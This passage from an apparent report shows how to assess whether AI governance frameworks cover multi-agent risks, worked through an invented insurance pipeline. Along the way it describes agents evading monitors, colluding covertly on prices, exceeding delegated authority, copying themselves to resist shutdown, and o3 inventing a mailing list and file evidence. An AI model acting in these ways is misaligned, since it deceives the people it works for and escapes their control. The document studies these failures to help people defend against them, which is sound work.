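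The results support the suspicion that much of the list is not about multi-agent risks. ENISA's framework predates most AI agents and has no guidance on trust between them, yet it scored at least 2 on 50.8% of the items. The scoring may have been lenient, many of the items may need only conventional security, or both. Either way, that percentage is a poor estimate of how well the framework covers multi-agent risks.

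### Collusion and miscoordination

None of the nine categories is about agents that collude, misunderstand each other or make the same mistakes. This is partly because the model's instructions were to look for threats as an attacker would. But security research can cover these failures too. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) follows Hammond and colleagues in treating miscoordination, conflict and collusion as distinct ways for multi-agent systems to fail. It also notes that hidden collusion can arise from badly specified rewards, without anyone planning it.

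Collusion does appear in a few of the individual threats. In one, agents learn together how to evade monitoring. In another, attackers poison the agents' training so that they develop implicit agreements to misbehave. The threat closest to market collusion involves an auction for computing resources. Attackers enter several agents, build up the agents' reputations on low-value tasks, and then coordinate their bids on valuable ones. The proposed controls include designing auctions so that honest bidding is each agent's best strategy, and analyzing bids for suspicious patterns. These controls are sensible where somebody runs the auction and can set its rules. They would do little about two shops whose pricing agents have each learned not to undercut the other, because there is no auctioneer to apply them.

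The refund example comes closer to miscoordination. Customers who want refunds go from a general agent to a technical agent and then to a billing agent. Each team sees complaints about its own agent and retrains it, but nobody combines the complaints, so no team discovers that the routing is at fault. In the study's hypothetical figures, sending customers directly to the right agent cuts the average chain from 2.4 agents to 1.2. The study lists this failure under "Detection Evasion and Attack Exploitation", though it involves neither. A framework could score 3 there for protecting its logs from attackers without helping the three teams find the fault.

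The study covers shared errors no better, although they are the multi-agent risk with the strongest evidence. Nguyen and colleagues credit NIST's Generative AI Profile for its treatment of prompt injection, supply chains and poisoned data, but do not mention its passage on algorithmic monocultures. Under their list of threats, a framework gains more from general advice about suppliers than from naming algorithmic monoculture, which could make five fraud-detection agents fail together.

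A security list could include such failures and still be a security list. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes adding hallucinations that spread between agents, goals that drift without malicious influence, and covert coordination that nobody designed. It also suggests testing how well agents coordinate, in addition to the usual tests of whether they resist attack. Frameworks that mainly describe attacks, such as ATLAS, would probably score lower against a list with those additions.

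## Carrying out a coverage assessment

An assessor can avoid most of the problems in the 193-threat study by defining the system and its boundary, choosing the list of risks, recording the version of each framework and writing the rubric before scoring anything. Two people then score the frameworks separately and settle the differences they can. The assessor weights the results and reports a range wherever doubt remains.

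### Decisions to make before scoring

The assessment starts with the boundary because it determines which controls the user can apply. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority. Their example of the first setting is an internal claims-processing pipeline. An insurer whose customers send their own agents is only partly in that setting, so its assessor should state whether those agents are inside the boundary.

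The assessor should choose the list of risks before reading the frameworks closely, since it is tempting to list the risks that a familiar framework covers well. Each risk needs a definition and an example from the system, because a name alone can mislead. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares government documents with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and scams and of weapons and cyberattacks, so a reader cannot be sure which risk each entry's count belongs to.

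The version assessed matters because publishers revise frameworks quickly. For example, companies can use the Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary framework to report how they manage AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.0 of this framework, from May 2026, includes explicit questions about agentic AI. An assessor who scored the original version from February 2025 could report a gap that no longer exists. The assessor should also list any companion documents that count as part of a framework.

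### Four questions for each risk

For each risk, the scorer answers four yes-or-no questions about the framework, one for each kind of coverage gap:

1. Does it name the risk?
2. Does it give a control?
3. Can the user apply the control?
4. Can the user test whether the control works?

Each yes should come with the passage that supports it. For the first question, Hung and colleagues usefully require that a document address the risk itself. A description of oversight bodies, for instance, does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how those bodies might fail. Likewise, a chapter on how agents exchange messages doesn't name miscoordination unless it mentions that the agents may misunderstand each other.

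For the second question, the control should be specific enough for an engineer to start building it, and the scorer should write down how it would prevent or limit the failure. Published documents often omit this link. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. A framework can also give a control for a risk it never names. For example, a quota meant for attackers might also stop two confused agents from sending a claim back and forth all night. The answers are then no to the first question and yes to the second. If there is no control, the last two answers are no.

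A single score from 1 to 3 hides these distinctions. Suppose one framework warns about vague handoffs without suggesting a control, and another recommends a control that depends on a certification scheme nobody has set up. Both might receive a 2, even though the insurer could fill the first gap by designing a form but would have to wait for others to fill the second.

Such scales can also combine qualities that should be scored separately. Hung and colleagues give a 2 for a brief mention with no specific measures and a 3 for comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph long. A one-sentence rule to reject any form without a policy date fits neither description, although it may be more useful than a page of principles. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 instruments on 29 kinds of risk, with an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 3. The top score requires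 both provisions and a way to enforce them. Enforcement matters when judging a law, but a voluntary technical standard could not score 3 on this scale, however good its controls were.

### An illustration with two invented frameworks

Suppose the insurer adds a third agent to its claims pipeline to approve or reject each payment the assessing agent proposes. All three agents run on the same model, and the insurer governs all of them. Claimants' agents are outside the boundary.

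The insurer compares two frameworks, A and B, on six risks. A was written mainly for security teams, and B more with reliability in mind. Both frameworks and all the scores below are invented.

| Risk | What framework A offers | What framework B offers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Nothing | Compare a sample of decisions with the original records and count how often all the agents were wrong |
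| Conformity | A warning about attackers who forge agreement between agents | Make a reviewing agent record its own answer before it sees another agent's |
| Cascading failure | Hold any payment far above the usual amount | Attach a reliability certificate from an accredited laboratory to each agent's output |
| Miscoordination | Advice to "validate the meaning of messages" | Give the agents a shared glossary |
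| Conflicting goals | Enforce spending limits in software, counting split payments together | Advice to consider them |
| Malicious instructions that spread | Filter commands out of messages between agents | Nothing |

Two scorers answer the four questions without consulting each other. In the next table, YYNN means that a framework names the risk and gives a control, but the user can neither apply nor test that control.

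| Risk | A, scorer 1 | A, scorer 2 | B, scorer 1 | B, scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | NNNN | NNNN | YYYY | YYYY |
| Conformity | YNNN | NNNN | YYYY | YYYY |
| Cascading failure | YYYY | YYYY | YYNN | YYYN |
| Miscoordination | YYYN | YNNN | YYYN | YYYY |
| Conflicting goals | YYYY | YYYY | YNNN | YNNN |
| Malicious instructions that spread | YYYY | YYYY | NNNN | NNNN |

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

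The scorers gave the same answer to 43 of the 48 questions, or 89.6%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they had answered at random. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when two scorers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer says yes. Here the first scorer said yes to 30 of the 48 questions and the second to 29. If they had given those answers at random, they would have agreed on (30/48 × 29/48) + (18/48 × 19/48), or 52.6%, of the questions. Kappa is therefore (0.896 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526), or about 0.78.

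This figure slightly overstates the scorers' agreement, because the rule about missing controls determined some answers automatically. Leaving out the last two questions wherever either scorer found no control removes ten answers. The scorers then agree on 34 of the remaining 38, and kappa falls to 0.71.

Even a kappa of 0.71 would be a good result. When Saeri and colleagues had people judge whether passages from company documents acknowledged any AI risk, kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of people and from 0.64 to 0.88 between people and a language model. A model can therefore be a reasonable second scorer, but two models would be a poor pair because they share errors. Kappa measures consistency, and two consistent scorers can both be wrong. Saeri and colleagues had a person review every final classification.

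The scorers then discuss their differences. They agree that A doesn't name conformity, because its warning concerns only forged agreement, and that "validate the meaning of messages" is too vague for an engineer to implement. The second scorer had thought the insurer could require reliability certificates in its contracts, but accepts that no laboratory issues them yet.

They can't agree on whether the insurer could test B's glossary. One would give the agents ambiguous phrases and count the misreadings. The other objects that the framework doesn't specify which phrases to use or how many misreadings are acceptable. The assessor leaves the question open and calculates the results both ways, because forcing a decision would make the result look more certain than it is.

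### Weighting the results

Reid and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure mode, a way a system can fail, from a risk, which also accounts for how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. An unweighted count treats the six failures as equally likely and harmful, so the insurer gives each one a weight from 1 to 3, based on the evidence for it and the losses it could cause. Shared errors and conformity each get 3. Cascading failure, miscoordination and malicious instructions each get 2, and conflicting goals get 1. The weights add up to 13.

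| Measure | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Control given | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Control the user can apply | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| All four answers yes, unweighted | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 or 3 of 6 (33% or 50%) |
| All four answers yes, weighted | 5 of 13 (38%) | 6 or 8 of 13 (46% or 62%) |

If B's glossary can't be tested, A scores 50% and B scores 33% before weighting. After weighting, A scores 38% and B scores 46%. A fully covers more of the risks, but B covers the two that matter most to the insurer. If the glossary can be tested, the frameworks tie before weighting, and B has a larger lead after weighting than it does when the glossary can't be tested.

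The insurer's security team might argue that malicious instructions should also have a weight of 3. A would then score 6 of 14, or 43%, and B would score 43% or 57%. A weight of 5 would give A 50% and B 38% or 50%, so A would lead or tie again. The assessor should choose the weights before seeing the scores, publish them, and state which changes would reverse the ranking. A company that already uses A may benefit more from ignoring the totals and adopting B's two controls for shared errors and conformity.

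### Keyword searches and automated maps

Searching each framework for terms such as "multi-agent" and counting the results is faster than a full assessment, but it misses some relevant passages (false negatives). For example, a search for "multi-agent" could miss the passage on "algorithmic monocultures" in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Keyword searches also return irrelevant passages (false positives), because terms such as "rogue agent" are used in different senses.

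A search's sensitivity is the share of relevant passages that it finds, and its precision is the share of its results that are relevant. If a framework contains ten relevant passages, and a search returns twelve passages of which six are relevant, its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 50%. Sensitivity matters more for a coverage assessment, because a scorer can discard irrelevant passages but can't score relevant ones that the search missed.

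Saeri and colleagues began their study of 200 of the largest companies with a keyword search. They searched for general terms such as "AI" and "machine learning", and for only four terms specific to multi-agent risks ("agentic AI", "AI ecosystem", "AI system interaction" and "multi-agent"). A language model and then a person judged the passages. The general terms could find a company that wrote about one model's errors passing to another without using any of the four specific terms. Only one of the 100 largest companies acknowledged a multi-agent risk. Poor keywords are less likely to explain this result because the search included general terms, although a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public.

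Language models can also score whole documents, as in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's mapping of about 1,000 AI governance documents. Hung and colleagues took 684 US federal documents from that mapping whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They found no mention of multi-agent risks in 675 of them, minimal coverage in eight and good coverage in one. They define breadth as the share of documents that mention a risk and depth as the share of those documents with good coverage, which gives a breadth of 1.3% and a depth of 11% for multi-agent risks.

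The depth figure is very unstable because one more "good" score among the nine documents would double it. The breadth figure is firmer, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's model tends to overstate coverage, so even nine documents may be too many. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the initiative compared five models with six human reviewers before the full mapping, but on only six documents. A systematic validation study was still under way as of the initiative's March 2026 data snapshot.

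Raw agreement would be a poor measure of the quality of such a map, because a program that answered "not mentioned" for every document would agree with 98.7% of the results on multi-agent risks, yet its kappa would be zero.

The map is also a poor guide to how well any particular framework covers these risks. It counts a section of a proposed bill and a major executive order as one document each, and it leaves out most general laws that also apply to AI. The January cut-off excludes the guidance for agents that US agencies published in May and October. The map does show that US federal documents on AI rarely discussed these risks before 2026, and an assessor could use it to find the few that did.

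### Counting what a benchmark tests

An assessment can also measure the coverage of tests instead of documents. King and colleagues report that ACE, their collection of agent sessions, spans 14 of 25 OWASP threat categories, three of them only in part, so it fully covers 11 (44%). The 25 categories are OWASP's ten risks for language model applications and the 15 agentic threats in the first version of its threat list. That list now has 17 threats, so the same 11 categories would be 41% of the current total of 27.

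Each category ACE tests adds one to the count, no matter how thorough the testing is. Six of ACE's twelve attack types involve tool misuse, for example, while only one involves the supply chain. The count also doesn't measure a framework's coverage, since OWASP has an entry for all 25 categories whether or not anyone tests them. ACE contains only single agents, so even a count of 25 would have revealed little about interaction between agents.

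A benchmark for a risk still gives a scorer a concrete reason to answer yes to the rubric's fourth question, provided that the insurer could run something similar on its own agents.

### Checking the scores against an incident

A framework can score well on a rubric and still recommend controls that would not have stopped a real failure. To test for this, an assessor can take an incident that did not inform the rubric and ask, at each step in it, which of the framework's controls would have changed the outcome.

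The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents with their own computers share a group chat and work towards a common goal. In May and June 2025, its agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named after the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

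Inventing the list was a single-agent failure, but it became a multi-agent one when the other agents accepted the list and recorded it in their memories. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such a record is hard to correct. The Village's agents regularly condense their memories, and the summaries tend to keep a conclusion but drop the doubts and reasoning behind it. When several agents then repeat the conclusion, they treat their agreement as further evidence.

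Several common controls would not have helped. Authentication would only have confirmed that o3 sent the message. A vote would have failed because all four agents treated the list as real. Using models from three different developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) did not help either.

The most promising control is an ordinary program that checks a claim about a file before any agent can save it to memory. The program would have to open the file and count the contacts, because checking only that the file existed would have let Sonnet's empty one through. It would also have to ignore evidence the agents supply. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, notes that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there.

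Two other controls would have limited the damage. The organisers corrected the agents by messaging them, but the false entries stayed in the agents' memories. A tool for deleting an entry from every agent's memory at once would probably have worked better. A time limit on fruitless searches would have saved most of the four days, though the agents would still have treated the list as real.

The incident exposes a weakness in framework A's scores. A received four yeses for cascading failure because its control holds unusually large payments. But that control would miss a payment of ordinary size that was approved because the insurer's triage agent invented a repairer's report and the other two agents relied on it. B's comparison with the original records would reveal the invention, but only if the claim was in the sample. The assessor could reasonably give A's result as a range as well, from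 33% to 50% unweighted and from 23% to 38% weighted, depending on whether partial protection against cascading failure counts.

Incident records can also be inaccurate or hard to tell apart. AI Digest warns that a language model wrote the summary in its timeline and that it may contain inaccuracies. The recap says the search lasted four days, but in the timeline people were already trying to correct the agents on day 63, and an organiser's correction is dated day 73. That correction also concerns lost responses to a sign-up form, which may have been a separate false belief. Kozobarich describes Village agents who searched for a non-existent document for a day and then interpreted the human correction as gaslighting. This may be the same episode, so an assessor who counted accounts might count one incident twice.

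One incident can show that a control is insufficient, but not how often the failure happens. The Village is unusual in publishing its agents' mistakes, and Kozobarich describes it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. Its 2025 agents were also less capable than current ones. Companies have little reason to publish similar failures, and some failures leave no obvious incident to record. Price collusion is one such failure, so its absence from incident records is weak evidence that it is rare.

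## Finding who can close each gap

An assessor who finds a gap still has to find someone who can close it. The insurer could redesign the handoff between its own agents within a week, but it cannot stop a rival's pricing agent from matching its prices or give every claimant's agent an identity that others will trust. Reid and colleagues organised their 2026 report around this difference in who can act. They sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share, and state who could apply each control.

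An assessor drawing the boundary considers three settings, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance (one organisation governs), federated governance (the organisations negotiate the rules or a marketplace sets them) and open environments (there is no common authority).

A company's tier depends on what its agents are connected to, not on how capable they are, and a company can change tiers by accident. The insurer's pipeline falls under singular governance until a claimant's assistant agent fills in the claim form. If the claimant has logged in and accepted terms that cover agents, the arrangement becomes federated. If the form accepts submissions from anyone, the insurer is in an open environment, and assessing only its own two agents may no longer be enough.

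### Tracing causes and limiting authority

Within one organisation, the same managers can apply every control. Reid and colleagues examine four practices that become harder with several agents: tracing causes, limiting delegated authority, human oversight and evaluation.

Suppose the insurer pays a claim on a lapsed policy and wants to know why. Parts of the record may be missing or spread across different agents' logs. Or the record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. There may also be no decisive step, because several reasonable actions together led to the payment. In that case, better records don't help much, and the insurer can trace the payment only to the agents as a group.

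The main control is a log of the whole chain, including every message and what the receiving agent inferred from it. At the insurer, such a log could show that the assessing agent read "appears current" as a confirmation. Each running copy of an agent needs its own identifier and a named owner. The insurer should also decide in advance who is responsible for the whole payment process, including when no single agent was at fault.

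Software can search these logs for the cause, but not yet reliably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several methods on a benchmark of failed runs, and all of them are markedly worse at finding the faulty step than the faulty agent. An engineer who knows only that the triage agent was at fault still has to find the message to fix. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, and reports that language models do well when the scoring allows for this. In the case of the lapsed policy, the triage agent's guess and the assessing agent's acceptance of it are both reasonable explanations, and the insurer should fix both. But if two suppliers had to share the cost of the payment, they would still need a rule for dividing it.

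Delegation can give an agent more power than anyone intended. In a "confused deputy" failure, an agent without permission to do something asks one that has it, and the second agent complies because it treats the request as approved. The remedy is to pass on only the authority that each task needs, and to check it again at every important action. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers a procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal above $10,000. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this.

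Agents that start other agents need a further control. If the insurer shuts down a coordinating agent, the helpers it started may keep running with nobody in charge. The shutdown should stop them too, and a time limit on each helper will stop any that the signal misses. Companies can do most of this with the systems they already use to manage logins and permissions. None of these controls would prevent the assessing agent from making a bad payment it is authorized to make.

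### Human oversight

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct proposals tend to trust the next one, and repeated requests for approval make them less attentive. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload per reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse can go through automatically, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. Reviewers also need the power to pause the agents and undo their work.

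An organisation can measure whether its reviewers still catch mistakes. The insurer might add 40 payments it knows are wrong to the review queue. Suppose reviewers catch 34 of them when they have plenty of time, but only 20 at their usual pace. The workload causes the 14 extra misses, and more reviewers could prevent them. The six that reviewers miss even with plenty of time probably have a different cause, such as a screen that shows the triage agent's summary but not the policy record.

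With several agents, the reasoning behind a decision may also be spread over many messages. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a diagram of how information moved between the agents, then testing whether the reviewers can reconstruct finished cases. They also advise keeping monitors' scores out of the agents' training, because rewarding agents for satisfying a monitor can train them to evade it.

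### Why agents that pass separately can fail together

One explanation is that agents given only part of a job can miss a rule that applies to all of it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical rules less closely. Transcripts suggested that agents working on narrow parts of a problem dropped constraints that applied to the whole job, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

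Something similar could happen at the insurer. Suppose it gives bereaved customers extra time to file a claim. The triage agent reads about a customer's bereavement but leaves it out of the summary, and the assessing agent rejects the claim because it arrived late. Each agent could still pass a test of its own task, because the triage agent summarised the damage correctly and the assessing agent correctly applied the standard deadline.

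A weak agent can also undermine a strong one. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that strong models made nearly no errors when they read a set of files themselves, but made far more when weaker models read the files for them.

The allied guidance recommends testing an agent with and without the others. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, explains how to read the result. If the failure stays the same without the connection, the interaction didn't cause it. If it becomes rarer or less serious, the interaction was making it worse, and if it disappears, it depended on the combination. This method works for the late claim, where the insurer can give the assessing agent the customer's original email, but not for collusion, which takes more than one agent. A test for collusion has to keep the agents connected and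 change something else, such as whether sellers can see each other's prices.

### Injecting faults at the handoffs

Chaos testing and MAS-FIRE both rely on fault injection, which means deliberately breaking something. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, using 100 tasks that included web browsing, office work and software engineering. In the simplest arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision.

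The experiment first runs a task normally, then repeats it while a program intercepts one message between the sender and the receiver. The program can drop the message, delay it, remove part of it, change its content or replace it with an old one. The researchers check that the damage reached the receiver, follow what later agents did with the message, and score the final result separately. The last two steps matter because a system can recover from a bad message, or reach the right result while relying on bad evidence.

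Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The share depended heavily on the fault. It was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the worker's evidence never arrived. An insurer that tested its pipeline only by cutting the connection would therefore learn little about what happens when a summary arrives without a policy date.

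These figures include some runs in which the answer was right. In one example, Zhou and colleagues counted a failure even though the final answer matched the expected one, because the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. This standard is strict but suits insurance, because a payment based on a guess about the policy is correct only by luck.

Another arrangement sent the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent as well as through the verifier. It succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the simple chain. The advantage is this large because five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff of evidence, where a second route helps. When a fault occurred before the evidence reached the second route, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point.

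Changing the arrangement still helped much more than changing the model. Adding the second route rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the comparison doesn't show how much a leading commercial model would help.

Protection also has to fit the fault. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates dealt with delivery problems but did little about missing content. To recover missing content, an agent had to check the evidence and fetch it again from a source the fault had not reached, because a second copy of the same damaged message was useless. In one experiment, the arrangement with two routes completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted faulty evidence along the way. A company that scored only final results would have missed these errors.

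The insurer could run a small version of this test on 200 old claims with known outcomes. It would process each claim normally, then again with the policy date deleted from the triage agent's summary. To keep ordinary mistakes from inflating the result, Zhou and colleagues count only the cases that the system gets right when nothing is damaged:

loss = damaged runs that fail / all damaged runs, counting only cases where the normal run succeeded

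Suppose the pipeline normally gets 180 of the 200 claims right, but gets 63 of those wrong without the date. The loss is 63/180, or 35%. The insurer can then give the assessing agent access to the policy record and repeat the test. It can also set a pass mark, such as a loss below 2%. The official guidance for agents mostly leaves out pass marks.

Companies don't have to build all the software for this themselves. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can drop messages between agents, make tools time out and delay a model's response, and that records each fault in the run's log. A team using such a tool should also test with damaged content, which is harder to notice than missing messages.

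### What limits these tests

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents that can all message each other have 90 one-way links. With five kinds of fault on each link, there are 450 tests of a single fault and 101,025 tests of two faults at once. Each test needs repeating because the same starting point can lead to different results, and detecting rare failures takes the most runs. Even after 1,500 runs without a failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 500.

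A company can reduce the amount of testing by allowing fewer links between agents. If the insurer's agents can pass claims only from triage to assessment and back, the company has two links to test. Letting agents converse freely may be more flexible, but the company then has to test many more combinations or accept that some remain untested.

Testers also need to know what the right behaviour is. *FLARE* (2026) points out that an agent's job is often defined across prompts, descriptions, code comments and configuration files, and that nobody has found a way to describe everything a multi-agent system might do. If the insurer's assessing agent has instructions in one file to settle small claims quickly and in another to verify every policy, a tester can't say which result counts as a failure.

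The system may also change after the test, as developers update models, agents adjust to each other, and new agents arrive. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that is tested in a marketplace with a handful of others and six months later competes with dozens for the same places. They recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour to detect drift, and updating the simulated environment from time to time. Both are necessary, because an agent whose behaviour has not changed can still fail if the agents around it have changed.

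### Collusion between companies

When a system's agents belong to different companies, each company's framework covers only part of the system. Shared rules can bind all the companies, and a marketplace or other shared platform can enforce some of those rules in software.

Reid and colleagues argue that controls such as monitoring agents' written reasoning must be compulsory for everyone, because companies usually gain when their agents collude. They distinguish between agents that discuss prices openly, those that adapt to each other's public prices, and those that hide signals in ordinary messages or bids. Reading agents' messages is likely to reveal only open discussion.

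Competition authorities have powers that a company's risk framework lacks. They can demand records from several companies at once, and they can penalise conduct that harms customers even if it profits every company under investigation. But the bans on cartels in the United States and the European Union depend on some form of agreement or coordination between companies. If two shop owners agree to fix prices through their agents, they break the law as any other cartel would. If each agent learns separately that price cuts are unprofitable, there may be no agreement for authorities to find.

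Recent legislation narrows this gap only slightly. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such software in an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law may help when rivals subscribe to the same pricing service. It does much less about two shops whose separate agents only watch public prices. Even if both agents run on the same language model, someone would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

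A marketplace can act sooner because it sees every seller's prices and can suspend a seller for breaking its terms without going to court. In an example from Reid and colleagues, the marketplace looks for matching price rises and suspends the agents involved. But honest sellers also raise prices at the same time when their costs go up. If the wholesale price of kettles rises by 10%, nearly every shop will soon charge more for them. The marketplace would need cost data, or at least a comparison with similar products, before it could treat matching price rises as suspicious.

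A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also not want to look closely, since it can earn more when prices are higher. It has no power over sales made elsewhere. For example, the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software set prices on their own forecourts, so only a public authority could have intervened.

The agents' logs may be the best evidence, since written plans like those in the experiments by Fish and colleagues may show why an agent keeps its price high. Companies that find such reasoning in their logs have a reason to act, but they may decide not to keep logs if they expect to find it. A marketplace can prevent this by requiring its sellers to keep logs.

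### Decisions that many agents make at once

Agents can also cause trouble by reacting the same way to the same information. Suppose 40,000 customers have agents that compare insurance prices every day and switch whenever they can save $20. One insurer cuts its premium by $25, and all 40,000 apply at once. It raises its price to cope, so the agents move to the next insurer, which has to do the same. Each agent served its customer well, but the insurers can no longer predict how many policies they will have next week.

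An insurer could protect itself by limiting how many new policies it sells in a day, but the remaining agents would take the same problem to its competitors. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction, and circuit breakers that pause or slow trading when many agents act together.

Stock markets have long used such halts. US exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day. But halts can backfire. China suspended its circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, partly because investors seemed to sell early to get out before it stopped trading. For limits on shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger secret so that agents cannot exploit it, but this would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the operator had used it fairly.

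Insurance switching would be harder to halt than share trading. Insurers sell through their own websites, brokers and several comparison sites, so nobody sees all the switching as it happens. A delay could also leave someone without cover on the day they need it. A regulator could exempt people about to lose their cover and delay only those switching to save money, but a single comparison site couldn't impose that rule on the others.

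Halts don't address persistent errors that companies share, such as employers' models rejecting the same applicants in the simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues. No sudden movement would trigger a halt, and each employer would see only its own rejections. Members of a federated system could agree to disclose which models they use, and a regulator could require the same of employers in general. Whoever received the disclosures would at least know where to look for applicants whom every model rejects.

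### Agents whose workings nobody else can see

A company usually can't inspect another company's agent, read its logs or copy it into a test environment. The two companies' agents may also misunderstand each other, even when they use a fixed form. A claimant's agent might enter the day the claimant discovered a leak as the "date of loss", while the insurer means the day the pipe burst. If the policy began between those two dates, the insurer could pay a claim it doesn't owe. Shared definitions would help, as would having both agents restate the terms before anything becomes binding.

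After a dispute, each side needs records that the other can rely on. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its part of a shared log so that it can't later change what it recorded, although the signature doesn't prove that the entry was true. Before deployment, companies could test their agents in a shared environment. If a company's partners refuse, it could use simulated agents instead, but the evidence would be weaker because the company has to guess how the real agents behave. Competitors can cooperate, as they did in a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

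With a shared identity system for agents, a company could find out who is responsible for the agent it is dealing with. Payment companies have started to provide part of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some bank cards. It lets the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank see that an agent made a purchase, which helps when a customer disputes a payment. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time. But recognising an agent doesn't show whether it misread its instructions, or whether two pricing agents have stopped undercutting each other.

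Identity systems can also show when one person owns many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. A reputation system that counted each agent's opinion separately would be easy to manipulate, but if every identity could be traced to an owner, the system could count each owner once.

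### Risks that no existing actor holds

In an open environment, a company can still restrict its own agents to a few harmless actions, or treat every outside agent as a possible attacker. For example, the insurer could accept a claim from any agent but let only its own software decide whether a policy is valid. These restrictions protect the company rather than the wider environment, where Reid and colleagues identify several risks that nobody is in a position to manage.

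**Issuing and cancelling identities.** The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents in general. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has little reason to identify anyone else's. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates and became nearly universal. Cancelling an identity is harder than issuing one, because the issuer may not know who is relying on it. Short expiry periods reduce this problem but work badly for agents that run for months.

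**Stopping a failure that crosses platforms.** If a popular tool in a public directory starts returning corrupted data, one platform can block it, but agents elsewhere will keep using it and passing on the results. A wider halt would require several operators to act together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect them if the interruption caused losses. Stock exchanges have rules for such halts, and internet security teams have ways to coordinate, but nobody has brought agent platform operators together to agree on their own.

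**Shutting down ownerless agents.** An agent that could copy itself and obtain computing power might keep running after its owner tried to stop it. The owner can set spending limits beforehand, and developers can withhold models that can do this. Once the copies are running on other people's machines, no one has the authority to shut them all down.

A group of agents might acquire an ability that none of its members has, or a few agents might gain control of the directories and reputation systems that the rest rely on. In an open environment, no single operator mediates all the agents' interactions, and the methods for detecting such changes are at an early stage.

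Of these risks, identity fraud and corrupted tools have already appeared, but Reid and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale. They cite UK AI Security Institute research which found that, among tools available through a common protocol, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. This shows that AI is writing a growing share of the tools agents use, but it doesn't show that agents control those tools.

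Companies seldom publish their failures, so public databases contain mainly dramatic incidents, and the smaller failures that companies find internally rarely reach anyone who could learn from them. Gradual harms are even harder to record. If organisations gradually hand decisions to agents, each change may look sensible while people lose influence over their own lives, with no single decision to challenge.

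### Familiar controls or new institutions?

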